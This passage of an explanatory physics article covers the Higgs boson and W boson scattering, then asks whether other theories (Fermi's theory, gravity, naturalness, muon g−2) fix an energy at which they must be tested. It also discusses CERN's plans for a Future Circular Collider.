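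CMS measured a W mass of 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, which agrees with the Standard Model and is 73 MeV below CDF's value. When Fischer and colleagues use CMS's measurement as the only W mass in their fit, they infer a Higgs mass of 116 +27/−23 GeV. With an earlier W mass measurement from ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the LHC, they infer 104 +36/−29 GeV.

The main result uses a May 2026 average of W boson mass measurements from ATLAS, CMS, LHCb, D0 and LEP, but not CDF. The average is 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV, and the five sources agree closely, with a p-value of 0.97. The groups that prepared it first recalculated each result with the same description of the quarks and gluons inside the proton. CDF's recalculated value was 80,432 ± 16 MeV, still almost four standard deviations from the others. Including it would have reduced the p-value to about 0.0006.

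The other experiments agree with one another, which is a strong reason to suspect an error in CDF's measurement, but nobody has identified one. The close match between the inferred and measured Higgs masses therefore depends partly on leaving CDF's result out. If CDF's value proved correct, it would be evidence for new particles, but the W mass alone would not determine their masses, because a heavy particle that interacts strongly can cause the same shift as a lighter one that interacts weakly.

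## Reading the result: the 2012 discovery and later tests of W boson scattering

Experimenters searched for the Higgs boson one mass at a time, comparing their data with the number of events the Standard Model predicts for each mass. If they found too few events, they excluded that mass at 95% confidence, meaning that a Standard Model Higgs boson with that mass would have produced a stronger signal at least 95% of the time.

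### Closing the mass window

LEP's collision energy limited how heavy a Higgs boson it could detect, because it searched for Higgs bosons produced together with Z bosons. In its final year, its collisions reached about 209 GeV, of which 91 GeV went into the Z boson's mass. In 2000 one of its four experiments recorded a few collisions that looked like a Higgs boson of about 115 GeV, but CERN closed LEP that November to make room for the LHC. The final analysis of all four experiments put the excess at only 1.7σ and excluded masses below 114.4 GeV.

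Fermilab's Tevatron, which collided protons with antiprotons at 1.96 TeV, was most sensitive to a Higgs boson with a mass of about 165 GeV. A Higgs boson of that mass decays almost entirely into two W bosons, which are fairly easy to recognise. One just above LEP's limit decays mostly into bottom quarks, which proton collisions also produce in enormous numbers without a Higgs boson. Searches therefore settled the lowest masses last, even though the precision fits favoured them.

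The LHC ran at 7 TeV in 2011 and overtook the Tevatron within months.

| Search | Data | Masses excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LEP, final result | Up to 209 GeV | Below 114.4 GeV |
| Tevatron, 2010 | 1.96 TeV | 162–166 GeV |
| ATLAS and CMS combined, November 2011 | 7 TeV, up to 2.3 fb⁻¹ each | 141–476 GeV |
| CMS, early 2012 | 7 TeV, nearly 5 fb⁻¹ | 127–600 GeV |
| Tevatron, July 2012 | 1.96 TeV, up to 10 fb⁻¹ | 100–103 and 147–180 GeV |

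By early 2012 a Standard Model Higgs boson had to lie either between about 115 and 127 GeV or above 600 GeV. ATLAS and CMS had both seen small excesses near 125 GeV, but neither reached 2.5σ once corrected for the chance of a random fluctuation anywhere in the mass range searched.

### The discovery

In 2012 the LHC raised its collision energy to 8 TeV, and by June ATLAS and CMS had each roughly doubled their data. On 4 July ATLAS announced an excess of 5.0σ at about 126.5 GeV, and CMS one of 4.9σ at about 125.3 GeV. By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery at 5σ, which a random fluctuation would reach about once in 3.5 million tries. The papers that followed reported significances of 5.9σ for ATLAS and 5.0σ for CMS, using about 5 fb⁻¹ at 7 TeV and 5 to 6 fb⁻¹ at 8 TeV from each experiment.

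Most of the evidence came from two rare decays. About 0.2% of Higgs bosons decay into two photons, and about 0.01% decay into two Z bosons that each turn into a pair of electrons or muons. The detectors measure photons, electrons and muons so precisely that the Higgs boson appears as a narrow peak. *Combined measurements and interpretations of Higgs boson production and decay* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) quotes more recent masses of 125.08 ± 0.12 GeV from CMS and 125.11 ± 0.11 GeV from ATLAS.

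This was the simplest outcome on the list, a boson far below 1 TeV. For a mass of 125 GeV, the Standard Model formula gives λ = 0.13, about 1% of the value at which the unitarity limit applies. The J = 0 partial wave for W boson scattering then levels off at about 0.01, so perturbation theory works very well. These figures assume that the energy of the Higgs field has its Standard Model form. The ATLAS Collaboration (2026) tested this assumption in *Combination of Higgs boson measurements at √s = 13 TeV* by looking for pairs of Higgs bosons, but the strength of the field's self-interaction could still be anywhere from −1.5 to 6.5 times the predicted value.

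Experiments at the LHC found the boson when the collider was running at little more than half its design energy, with a small fraction of the data needed to study strong WW scattering. The no-lose theorem had also covered cases much harder to detect than the one that occurred.

### If the last window had closed

If the 2012 data had also excluded the region around 125 GeV, physicists would have concluded that no boson with exactly the Standard Model's properties existed below about 600 GeV, which would have contradicted the precision fits. A Higgs boson might still have existed if it was heavier than 600 GeV and too broad to recognise, if it was light but produced too rarely to detect, or if it decayed into particles that the searches ignored. Otherwise, W bosons would have had to scatter strongly above 1 TeV.

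The LHC could not yet have distinguished these cases. Chanowitz's "no-lose" amount of data was 150 fb⁻¹ at 14 TeV, and in July 2012 each experiment had about 10 fb⁻¹ at much lower energies. Each reached a comparable amount, about 140 fb⁻¹ at 13 TeV, only at the end of 2018. After a null result in 2012, physicists would therefore have had to wait at least six years for enough data, and the no-lose theorem would have been their main reason to expect a discovery.

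### How much of the growth the boson stops

Finding a light boson did not show that it stops all the growth, because a composite boson, or one of several Higgs bosons, would normally stop only part of it. Physicists describe the strength of the boson's interaction with W bosons by κ, the measured value divided by the predicted value.

Without the Higgs boson, the amplitude for longitudinal W bosons to scatter grows as (s + t)/v². At energies far above the boson's mass, the two Higgs diagrams contribute −κ²(s + t)/v². The sum is

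(1 − κ²)(s + t)/v²

The growth disappears only if κ is exactly 1. Otherwise the earlier calculation still applies, with s replaced by (1 − κ²)s, and the energy at which perturbation theory fails becomes

1.23 TeV / √|1 − κ²|

For κ = 0.95, κ² is 0.9025, so 9.75% of the growth remains. The square root of 0.0975 is 0.312, which gives a limit of 3.9 TeV. *WW Scattering in the Era of Post Higgs Discovery* (Chang, Cheung and colleagues, 2013) gives 3.8 TeV for the same case because it uses a starting figure of 1.2 TeV.

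| κ | Growth that remains | Energy at which perturbation theory fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no Higgs boson) | 100% | 1.2 TeV |
| 0.66 | 56% | 1.6 TeV |
| 0.90 | 19% | 2.8 TeV |
| 0.95 | 10% | 3.9 TeV |
| 0.99 | 2% | 8.7 TeV |
| 1 | None | No limit |

If κ is greater than 1, the Higgs diagrams overcompensate and the amplitude grows with the opposite sign. The formula still gives a limit, but a κ above 1 would require more exotic physics. CMS notes that κ is at most 1 in a wide class of theories, including those with any number of additional Higgs fields of the usual type.

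A measurement showing that κ differs from 1 would give physicists a new test scale, but one that agrees with 1 does not, because the true value could be arbitrarily close to 1.

### The measured couplings

Early data easily allowed for a second particle. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate for κ of 0.96, with an error of about 0.14, and point out that the true value could be as low as 0.66 if it were two standard deviations below the estimate. The limit would then have been 1.6 TeV, not much higher than the limit without any Higgs boson.

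Experimenters infer κ from how often Higgs bosons form and decay in each way. For example, they count the Higgs bosons that form when two W or Z bosons merge, and those that decay into W or Z pairs. But the share of decays that produce W bosons depends on the rate of all other decays, including any the detectors miss, so the inferred κ depends on what the analysis assumes about the other decays.

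| Experiment (2026 results) | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | One κ for W and Z, another for all quarks and leptons, no unknown decays | 1.002 +0.027/−0.026 |
| ATLAS | Separate κ for W and Z, charm quark tied to top quark, no unknown decays | W: 1.00 ± 0.04; Z: 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| ATLAS | As above, but charm quark free | W: 1.01 +0.09/−0.07; Z: 0.99 +0.09/−0.07 |
| ATLAS | One κ for W and Z, charm quark free, unknown decays allowed | 0.99 +0.09/−0.05 |
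| CMS | Separate κ for W and Z, no unknown decays | W: 1.05 +0.06/−0.05; Z: 1.07 ± 0.06 |

The charm quark matters because ATLAS can barely measure how strongly it interacts with the Higgs boson. If the Higgs boson decayed into charm quarks more often than expected, a smaller share of its decays would produce W and Z bosons, so it would have to interact with them more strongly to produce the observed rates.

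Unknown decays cause a similar ambiguity. If all the Higgs boson's interactions were stronger by the same factor, undetected decays could offset the increase and leave the usual event rates unchanged. ATLAS reduces this ambiguity by also measuring collisions in which the Higgs boson appears only at an intermediate stage, with far more energy than its mass would normally allow. The rate of these events does not depend on the boson's total decay rate. Using these measurements, ATLAS finds that at most 12% of Higgs decays are into invisible particles and at most 32% are into visible particles that its searches don't cover. In some theories proposed before the discovery, such decays could have hidden a Higgs boson completely, but they can't account for most decays of the one that was found.

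Under the most restrictive assumptions, the two-standard-deviation range around ATLAS's value is 0.95 to about 1.06. If κ lies in this range, the energy at which W boson scattering must change is at least 3.6 TeV. In the fit that allows unknown decays, the two-standard-deviation range is 0.89 to 1.17, and the limit could be as low as about 2 TeV. CMS's central value for the W boson, 1.05, would imply a limit of 3.8 TeV if it were exact, but it is only one standard deviation from 1.

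The signs of the couplings matter as well as their sizes. When two W bosons turn into two Z bosons, the Higgs diagram contains one interaction with W bosons and one with Z bosons, so the remaining growth is proportional to 1 − κ_W κ_Z. If κ_W were 1 and κ_Z were −1, the Higgs boson would double the growth instead of cancelling it. Most measurements depend on the square of κ_Z, so they don't determine its sign. One of CMS's fits allows κ_Z near −1 at 95% confidence, but a fit that includes the high-energy events described above excludes negative values of both couplings.

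### Measuring longitudinal W bosons

Measuring the Higgs boson's couplings tests the cancellation indirectly. A direct test requires measuring how often longitudinal W bosons scatter off each other. This is harder with a light Higgs boson than it would have been without one, because the cancellation leaves only a small scattering rate to detect.

*Evidence for longitudinally polarized W bosons* (2025) reports ATLAS's search in the like-charge channel, using 140 fb⁻¹ at 13 TeV. ATLAS selected collisions with two electrons or muons of the same charge, missing momentum from neutrinos, and two widely separated jets from the quarks that emitted the W bosons. The jets' combined mass had to exceed 500 GeV. ATLAS expected about 58% of the 475 selected events to be like-charge W pairs produced through the electroweak force. The Standard Model predicts that both W bosons are longitudinal in about 10%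 of these pairs, or roughly 28 of the 475 events.

A W boson's polarisation affects the angles and momenta of the leptons and jets, but physicists cannot determine it from a single event. ATLAS trained one neural network to separate W pairs from the background and others to separate the polarisations, then fitted the distribution of their scores. It found evidence at 3.3σ for pairs with at least one longitudinal W boson, compared with an expected 4.0σ. An earlier CMS study reached 2.3σ.

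The growth that the theorem concerns appears when both W bosons are longitudinal, and ATLAS did not detect such pairs. The Standard Model predicts a rate of 0.29 ± 0.07 fb for them, or about 40 events in the whole data set before losses in the detector. ATLAS measured 0.01 ± 0.21 fb, which is compatible with both the predicted rate and no such pairs. It set an upper limit of 0.45 fb, about 1.6 times the prediction.

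These numbers also depend on the reference frame used to define the polarisation. Two observers moving relative to each other can disagree about a W boson's direction of motion, and so about whether it is longitudinal. ATLAS's main result uses the frame in which the two W bosons have equal and opposite momenta. In the frame of the colliding quarks, the evidence for at least one longitudinal W boson falls to 2.5σ.

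ATLAS has since studied the WZ channel in *Evidence for longitudinally polarised Z bosons in electroweak W±Z production* (2026), adding 164 fb⁻¹ at 13.6 TeV to the earlier data. It expected only about 13% of the 1,599 selected events to be electroweak WZ production, and about 20 events to contain two longitudinal bosons. It found evidence for longitudinal Z bosons at 4.0σ and measured their share of the electroweak events as 32 ± 9%, compared with a prediction of 27%. The Z boson is easier to study than the W because both of its decay products are visible.

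For pairs in which both bosons are longitudinal, ATLAS could only set an upper limit of 12% of electroweak events, compared with a predicted 8%. Its limit for events with a longitudinal W boson is 19%, below the predicted 28%. Both channels therefore contain fewer longitudinal W bosons than expected, whereas strong scattering would normally produce more. The samples are small, so a shortfall of this size could easily be a fluctuation.

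Physicists have much stronger evidence for longitudinal pairs produced in other ways. *Observation of pair production of longitudinally polarized Z bosons* (2026) reports pairs of longitudinal Z bosons in events with four leptons, and cites an earlier 7.1σ result for longitudinal WZ pairs. In most of these events, a quark and an antiquark annihilate and produce the two bosons directly. No W or Z bosons collide in them, so they do not test whether the Higgs boson stops their scattering from growing with energy.

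### What more data could show

The High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade that should start around 2030, should eventually give each experiment about 3,000 fb⁻¹, more than 20 times the data in ATLAS's like-charge search. Almost all of the 0.21 fb error in that search is statistical, and statistical error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. With 3,000 fb⁻¹, it would fall from 0.20 to about 0.04 fb. If the other errors stayed the same, the total would be about 0.07 fb, and a signal at the predicted rate would have a significance of roughly 4σ. This estimate leaves out the slightly higher collision energy, which would help, and the larger number of simultaneous collisions, which would make the analysis harder. Studies by the experiments from around 2019 projected a lower significance, about 3σ from ATLAS and CMS together.

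Detecting the predicted rate would confirm that longitudinal W bosons scatter, but finding a small remaining growth is much harder. Chang and colleagues simulated such growth at 13 TeV, assuming a second Higgs boson with a mass of 2 TeV eventually stops it. They selected only events with high-energy leptons, where the difference should be largest. For κ = 0.5, the rate of events with two W bosons of opposite charge rose from 0.39 to 0.51 fb. For κ = 0.9, it rose only to 0.40 fb. In 3,000 fb⁻¹, that would add about 30 events to nearly 1,200, which is less than a typical random fluctuation. In the like-charge channel, the rate for two W⁺ bosons did not change at the precision they quote.

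A coupling of κ = 0.9 is already almost four standard deviations from the value ATLAS measured, at least under the most restrictive assumptions of its analysis. For a coupling this close to 1, counting Higgs bosons is therefore a more sensitive test than looking for the growth itself. W boson scattering is still an independent check, because it could reveal a new particle or force that leaves the Higgs couplings almost unchanged.

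The coupling measurements will also improve, but the energy limit will rise slowly, because close to κ = 1, halving the error raises it by only about 40%. In 2019 ATLAS and CMS projected that the full data set would reduce the error on κ to about 1.7% for the W boson and 1.5% for the Z boson. If the measured value for the W boson were then exactly 1, the true value could still be 0.966, two standard deviations lower, and perturbation theory would fail at about 4.8 TeV. Few of the LHC's collisions would produce W pairs with that much energy, so even a real deviation of this size might not visibly change W boson scattering there.

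## Checking whether other physical theories fix where their test must occur

The Higgs argument succeeded because it met six conditions, and one can check other theories against the same list.

1. In the accepted theory, a calculated quantity grows along an axis that experimenters can measure. In the Higgs case, the amplitude for longitudinal W bosons to scatter grows with energy.
2. The quantity runs into a limit that holds whether or not the new hypothesis is true. Probabilities have to add up to one with or without a Higgs boson.
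3. Measured constants determine where this happens. The Fermi constant alone gives an energy of about 1 TeV.
4. The listed outcomes cover every possibility. Either something stops the growth early, or W bosons scatter strongly.
5. An instrument can reach the crossing point and detect each outcome.
6. A null result is informative. If the LHC had ruled out strong scattering without finding a new particle, physicists would have known to search again below 1 TeV.

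A theory fixes the scale at which it must be tested if it has a quantity that grows, a firm limit on that quantity, and measured constants that determine where the quantity reaches the limit. The remaining conditions determine whether a particular experiment is guaranteed to give a decisive result.

### Fermi's theory and the W boson

Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory treats the radioactive decay of a neutron as an event at a single point, with no particle carrying the force. Theorists updated it in the 1950s, and Hung and Quigg noted in *Intermediate Bosons* (1980) that the updated version still accounted for every observed feature of such processes. But it conflicts with unitarity at high energy.

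T. D. Lee, in *A new high-energy scale?*, an article from 1972, calculated where. (He is not the Lee of the 1977 papers.) He considered a muon neutrino that hits an electron, after which a muon and an electron neutrino come out. Physicists express the likelihood of a collision as a cross section, the effective target area. In Fermi's theory it is

σ = 4G_F²p²/π

where p is the momentum of each particle when the two approach each other head-on with equal momentum. All of this scattering has J = 0, so unitarity limits σ to at most π/(2p²). The prediction rises with p while the limit falls, and they meet at

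p = (π²/8G_F²)^(1/4)

This is about 309 GeV per particle, or 617 GeV in total, which Hung and Quigg round to 600 GeV. Wulzer's figure of about 3 TeV for the same theory comes from the looser estimate 4πv.

Lee concluded that if a charged particle carried the weak force, its mass should be below about 300 GeV. Experiments at the time had shown only that the mass was above 2.5 GeV. He acknowledged that the truth might be much more complicated than a single W boson.

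Experimenters had been searching for the W boson since the early 1960s. The first neutrino beams showed that it had to be heavier than about 2 GeV, and searches in proton collisions from 1965 found nothing either. By 1980 an indirect method had set a lower limit of 30 GeV. In Fermi's theory, the cross section for neutrinos to hit protons and neutrons is proportional to the neutrino's energy. A W boson slows this growth once the energy reaches about M_W²/2M, where M_W is the mass of the W boson and M is the mass of a proton. For a W boson of 80 GeV that is about 3,400 GeV, far above the energy of any neutrino beam at the time.

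The minimum possible mass of the W boson had therefore risen more than tenfold. Its supporters could keep the idea after each failed search, but they could not have done so if the minimum had risen beyond a few hundred GeV.

By then the electroweak theory also predicted a W boson mass of about 82 GeV. In *Nonstandard Weak Bosons*, a lecture from shortly before the discovery, Sakurai warned that this prediction might be wrong even though the theory had passed every low-energy test. He described a different model, in which a neutral partner of the W boson mixes with the photon. It reproduced the same low-energy results but allowed a W boson as heavy as 170 GeV. A W boson at 150 GeV would have resolved the conflict in Fermi's theory just as well as one at 82 GeV.

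Fermi's theory had a test scale of 600 GeV, but CERN found the W boson with a collider that could not have reached that energy. The collider ran at 540 GeV, and each pair of colliding quarks carried only part of that. It could find a W boson at 80 GeV, but if it had found nothing, most of the range below 600 GeV would have remained unexplored. A discovery was guaranteed only with a series of larger machines.

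### The bottom quark and the origin of particle masses

The bottom quark, discovered in 1977, led to a similar argument. Wulzer considers a bottom quark and its antiparticle annihilating into two longitudinal W bosons. Without a top quark, the amplitude grows with the square of the energy and becomes too large before the energy reaches about 3 TeV. If the bottom quark can turn into a top quark by emitting a W boson, another diagram cancels this growth.

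The argument takes as established the theory of the W boson and the way the bottom quark interacts with the Z boson. It assumes that something limits the growth, but not that the missing particle is a top quark. The Tevatron produced the top quark after searches elsewhere had failed, but its full collision energy was below 2 TeV, so it could not have explored the whole range up to the limit.

Even with the top quark included, part of the growth remains. It is proportional to the energy instead of its square, and it exists because quarks and leptons have mass. In 1987 Thomas Appelquist and Michael Chanowitz calculated the energy at which it violates unitarity for a particle of mass m_f if there is no Higgs boson. Jäger and Willenbrock, in *Unitarity and the scale of fermion mass generation*, give the result as

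Λ_f < 8πv²/(√(3N) m_f)

where N is 3 for quarks and 1 for leptons. Whatever gives the particle its mass should appear below Λ_f. The limit is about 3 TeV for the top quark. Because m_f is in the denominator, it is much higher for lighter particles, at over 100 TeV for the bottom quark and about 1.7 million TeV for the electron.

Appelquist and Chanowitz themselves doubted whether this limit was relevant. In the Standard Model, the Higgs boson stops both this growth and the growth in W boson scattering, and it must be much lighter than 3 TeV to stop the latter. The limit matters only if different particles stop the two kinds of growth, as happens in a theory with two Higgs fields that Jäger and Willenbrock studied. If the fields' interactions stay weak, the heavier boson must be below about 1.5 TeV in the top quark's case. It can approach 3 TeV only if some interactions become very strong,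 and Jäger and Willenbrock were unsure whether such a model was physically possible.

The Higgs boson found in 2012 interacts with top quarks about as strongly as the Standard Model predicts, so it appears to stop most of the growth for them. The question remains open for the electron. Quigg (2016), in *Future Colliders Symposium in Hong Kong*, gives the predicted share of Higgs bosons that decay into an electron and its antiparticle as about five in a billion. He jokes that showing where the electron's mass comes from would deserve a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, since atoms could not exist without that mass. The Appelquist-Chanowitz limit does not help here, because nobody can build a collider that reaches a million TeV.

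### Gravity

Gravity also has a test scale. In the quantum version of Einstein's theory, the amplitude for two gravitons (the hypothetical particles of gravity) to scatter at energy E is about E²/M_P². The Planck mass M_P follows from Newton's constant and is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV. Near that energy the calculation fails, and some new theory has to replace the quantum version of Einstein's.

The argument rests on a measured constant and the same limit on amplitudes as before. Wulzer counts it as a genuine no-lose theorem, and it shows that the Standard Model and Einstein's theory cannot be complete. But the test would require nearly a million billion times the energy of the LHC's collisions. With magnets like the LHC's, a ring would have to be more than 2,000 light-years around to give protons this much energy.

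The new physics might appear at a much lower energy, as the W boson did, but the argument gives no reason to expect this. Finding nothing at 100 TeV would provide almost no evidence about quantum gravity. A well-founded test scale can therefore be useless for planning an experiment.

### Why naturalness gives no guarantee

Before the LHC started, many physicists expected it to find more than a Higgs boson. Their main reason was naturalness, the idea that a theory should not need very precise cancellations between unrelated numbers to match what we observe.

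The problem concerns the Higgs boson's mass. Suppose that the Standard Model holds up to an energy Λ, and that a deeper theory takes over above it and predicts this mass. The square of the mass is then the sum of two parts. One comes from loops of known particles with energies below Λ, mainly top quarks, and the other comes from the deeper theory. According to Wulzer, the first part is larger than the measured total by a factor of about

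Δ = (Λ/450 GeV)²

The second part must cancel almost all of the first. If Λ is 1 TeV, Δ is about 5 and the cancellation is unremarkable. Δ rises to about 500 at 10 TeV and to more than 10³² at the Planck mass, where the two parts would have to agree to 32 digits. New particles near 1 TeV could make such a cancellation unnecessary.

This argument resembles the unitarity argument in that a quantity grows with the square of an energy, and physicists know the constants well enough to calculate it. It differs in that quantum theory allows a large value of Δ, since two large numbers can cancel to any number of digits. Wulzer accepts that there is no sharp boundary and that people can set their own. Someone who tolerates a Δ of 10 expects new physics below 1.4 TeV, someone who tolerates 1,000 expects it below 14 TeV, and nobody can show that either is wrong. Physicists also disagree about how large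 an amplitude they can accept in W boson scattering, but only up to the limit that unitarity sets, because probabilities cannot exceed one.

Unlike the Higgs argument, the naturalness argument also assumes that a deeper theory derives the Higgs boson's mass from something else. The Standard Model does not predict this mass, so physicists measure it and put it in. Without a deeper theory, no cancellation has to be explained. Wulzer thinks it implausible that no such theory exists, but he does not rule that out.

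Quigg compared the two arguments in 2007. He took unitarity to show that something new must be present near 1 TeV. On naturalness he wrote, "We do not have a proof that Nature is not fine tuned", though he thought it highly likely that the LHC would find other new phenomena as well as a Higgs boson. By 2016 he described the naturalness puzzle as a problem for physicists' feelings about how nature should work. For nearly two decades, the main case for a new electron collider had been that it would study the light partner particles that supersymmetry predicts, but Quigg said that case had "vanished identically".

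Wulzer defends the search as a "No-Lose game" because finding nothing would also change how physicists think about the origin of the Higgs boson's mass. A null result raises the minimum value of Λ, and therefore of Δ. He argues that if Δ is above about 100, nobody may ever be able to calculate the mass in practice, even with the correct deeper theory. But each null result only makes naturalness somewhat less plausible, and there is no energy at which its supporters would have to abandon it.

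### A guarantee that depended on the muon

The muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and a number called g measures its strength. Without loops, g would be exactly 2. Physicists describe the effect of the loops by a = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00117. Undiscovered particles could also appear in the loops and change a slightly.

For about twenty years, the measured value of the muon's anomalous magnetic moment was higher than the predicted one. Capdevilla, Curtin and colleagues (2021), in *A No-Lose Theorem for Discovering the New Physics of (g−2)μ*, put the difference at (2.79 ± 0.76) × 10⁻⁹, or 3.7 standard deviations. They assumed the difference was real and caused by new particles, and asked how heavy those particles could be. A heavier particle has a smaller effect in a loop unless it interacts more strongly, and unitarity limits how strong the interaction can be, so the measured difference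 gives a maximum mass.

They divided all the possibilities into two groups instead of choosing one theory. In the first, the new particle is unaffected by electromagnetism and the weak force and interacts directly with the muon. Its mass can be at most about 3 TeV. In the second, these forces do affect some of the new particles, and at least one electrically charged particle must be lighter than about 100 TeV. Requiring naturalness lowers that limit to about 20 TeV. The limit falls to about 9 TeV if the new particles must also follow the known pattern of differences between types of quarks and leptons, which would explain why no experiment has detected a muon turning into an electron and a photon. All these limits assume one set of new particles and are higher if there are several.

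Capdevilla and colleagues used these limits to plan a search with colliders that would use muons instead of protons or electrons. Existing types of low-energy experiment would look for neutral particles lighter than about 1 GeV, and a 3 TeV muon collider would find heavier neutral particles. A 30 TeV muon collider could produce pairs of charged particles up to about 15 TeV each, enough to cover the most restrictive case even with ten sets of new particles. If it produced none, it could still detect their indirect effect on how often two muons turn into a Higgs boson and a photon. Physicists would then know that new particles existed below 100 TeV and that at least one of the extra assumptions was false.

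This meets most of the conditions, and its treatment of null results is unusually careful. Its weak point was the measured difference, because some calculations found no discrepancy. Capdevilla and colleagues noted this in 2021 and made confirming the anomaly the first step of the plan.

The prediction then changed. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) gives the difference between experiment and theory as (0.38 ± 0.63) × 10⁻⁹, consistent with zero. Most of the change in this difference came from theory. The least certain part of the calculation concerns photons that briefly turn into quarks. Theorists had previously derived it from the same kind of electron-positron data that the precision fits use, but CMD-3's results disagreed so strongly with earlier ones that theorists could no longer meaningfully combine the data. They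 replaced this input with lattice simulations, which had become precise enough, and the prediction rose by about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹.

In the formula of Capdevilla and colleagues, the maximum mass is inversely proportional to the square root of the difference. If the true difference were 0.38 × 10⁻⁹, the limit would rise from 100 TeV to about 270 TeV. If it is zero, there is no limit. The present uncertainty includes zero, so the argument no longer gives an energy by which something must appear.

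The anomaly could still return. Nobody has explained why the electron-positron experiments disagree, and Aliberti and colleagues call explaining the disagreement a key task for improving the prediction. Fermilab's final measurement, published in June 2025, has an error of 127 parts per billion (cited in *The Muon Magnetic Moment and Physics Beyond the Standard Model*, 2025). The theoretical error is about four times larger, so a small effect of new particles could go undetected.

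This was never a no-lose theorem by Wulzer's definition, because the anomaly was not an established fact. The Higgs argument depended on the Fermi constant, which is known to be nonzero because muons decay.

### Why no new guarantee is within reach

Wulzer argues that finding the Higgs boson left physicists without a guaranteed discovery in the foreseeable future, for the first time in fifty years. Similarly, Quigg wrote in 2016 that physicists had not yet found an argument that "points to a specific scale beyond the 1-TeV scale".

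The reason is that an amplitude is a pure number, while the Fermi constant is measured in inverse energy squared. In an amplitude, the constant has to be multiplied by the square of an energy, so the amplitude grows with energy. Newton's constant has the same units, so gravity has a limit too. The W boson removed the problem in Fermi's theory by replacing the Fermi constant with g, the strength of the W boson's interactions, which is a pure number. The top quark and the Higgs boson removed the remaining growth of the same kind. All the interaction strengths in the completed Standard Model are pure numbers, and none of its amplitudes grows as a power of the energy.

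The strengths of some interactions still change slowly, with the logarithm of the energy. According to Wulzer, none of them becomes too strong for perturbation theory below the Planck mass, where gravity requires a new theory anyway.

Physicists know that the Standard Model is incomplete because it does not explain dark matter, neutrino masses or why the universe contains more matter than antimatter. But the particles responsible could be too heavy for any planned collider to produce, or interact too weakly to detect. Some arguments favour particular masses. For example, Quigg noted in 2007 that a dark matter particle left over from the hot early universe would probably have a mass between 100 GeV and 1 TeV if it interacted about as strongly as the weak force. That range depends on a hypothesis about what dark matter is, so a failed search could count against the hypothesis without showing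 what mass the real particle must have.

| Case | Energy by which something new must appear | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi's theory | 0.6 to 3 TeV | W boson found at 80 GeV |
| Bottom quark without a partner | 3 TeV | Top quark found at 173 GeV |
| W boson scattering without a Higgs boson | 1.2 to 3 TeV | Higgs boson found at 125 GeV |
| Mass of the top quark | 3 TeV | The Higgs boson appears to stop most of the growth |
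| Gravity | About 10¹⁹ GeV | No instrument can reach it |
| Naturalness | None | No firm limit on the cancellation |
| Muon's magnetic moment | 100 TeV, if the 2021 difference were real | Difference consistent with zero |
| Dark matter | None | Known effects do not fix the particle's mass |

A measured deviation in the Higgs boson's interaction with W bosons could still provide a new guarantee, but experiments have found no such deviation so far.

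### Planning the next collider without one

CERN is now planning a successor to the LHC in these circumstances. The Future Circular Collider (FCC) would occupy a new tunnel 91 kilometres around. According to Swissinfo's *Un anillo para descifrar el cosmos*, the CERN Council backed its first version as the preferred flagship project on 22 May 2026, and a final decision should follow in 2028. The estimated cost is about 15 billion Swiss francs.

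Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* describes the project's two stages. From about 2045 to 2070, the first machine would collide electrons with positrons at up to 365 GeV. A proton collider would then replace it in the same tunnel and run at 100 TeV.

The case for the first stage rests on known particles. Electron-positron collisions produce a Higgs boson together with a Z boson most usefully at about 240 GeV, and 365 GeV is just enough to produce a pair of top quarks. The particles' known masses determine these energies, so the machine is certain to produce what it is meant to study. Its collisions would be much cleaner than the LHC's, and physicists could measure the Higgs boson's properties more precisely. However, they cannot promise that any of these measurements will disagree with the Standard Model.

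No calculation singles out 100 TeV as the energy for the second stage. The figure follows roughly from the size of the ring and the strength of the magnets that engineers hope to build. Quigg pointed out that it was a goal for a design study, and that a feasible and scientifically useful machine might have a different energy. Supporters also claimed that such a collider would test naturalness to one part in 10,000 instead of one in 100. Quigg called this "unpersuasive" as a justification, because the extra factor of 100 would not settle the question.

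Quigg preferred to argue from ignorance. As a student he was excited to read in a newspaper that the builders of an early electron collider did not know what would happen in its collisions. He advised physicists who wanted new colliders to remember the power of "We do not know". This is a reasonable argument for exploring, but it applies to any energy nobody has reached and does not help decide how much to spend.

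In 2026, advocates of the FCC cite both precise measurement and the hope of discovery. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, considers the scientific case clear but the project's completion far from certain. A headline from the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW) quotes CERN's Director-General, Mark Thomson, as wanting to find a whole family of Higgs bosons. Several Higgs bosons could exist, but no known argument shows that a second one must exist within the FCC's reach.

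Critics focus on this gap. NewsNowGR's *Πράσινο φως του CERN για τον αντικαταστάτη του Μεγάλου Επιταχυντή Αδρονίων (LHC)* reports their complaint that CERN is betting on hypothetical particles with no sign that they exist. Others fear that the FCC would absorb the field's money for decades and leave too little for alternatives such as linear colliders. They also worry about committing to a tunnel whose second machine needs technology that does not yet exist. The first complaint is weaker against the electron-positron stage, which would study a known particle, than against the proton collider.

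*Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) describes the science as settled but not the funding. NewsNowGR reports that CERN's own budget covers only about half the cost. Even with possible contributions from the European Union, the United States and private donors, 2 to 3 billion euros would be missing. In late October 2026, WinFuture still expected difficult negotiations (*Nachfolger des LHC*, 2026). A no-lose theorem would not necessarily have made them easy, since Congress cancelled the SSC even though that project had one.

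### What a bound adds to falsifiability

"A Higgs boson exists at some mass" is what the philosopher Karl Popper called a strictly existential statement. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934), he argued that no observation can refute such a statement, because nobody can search everywhere. No number of black ravens proves that white ravens don't exist, although a single white one would prove that they do. Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, so he classed isolated existence claims as metaphysical.

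He did not object to all existence claims. A claim about a limited region is testable because one can search the whole region, and an existence claim can also add to what a larger theory predicts. A limit on mass can make an existence claim testable in the same way as a limit on region. A Higgs boson that keeps W boson scattering weak must be lighter than about 1 TeV, so physicists can refute the claim that one exists by excluding every mass below that limit or by observing strong scattering.

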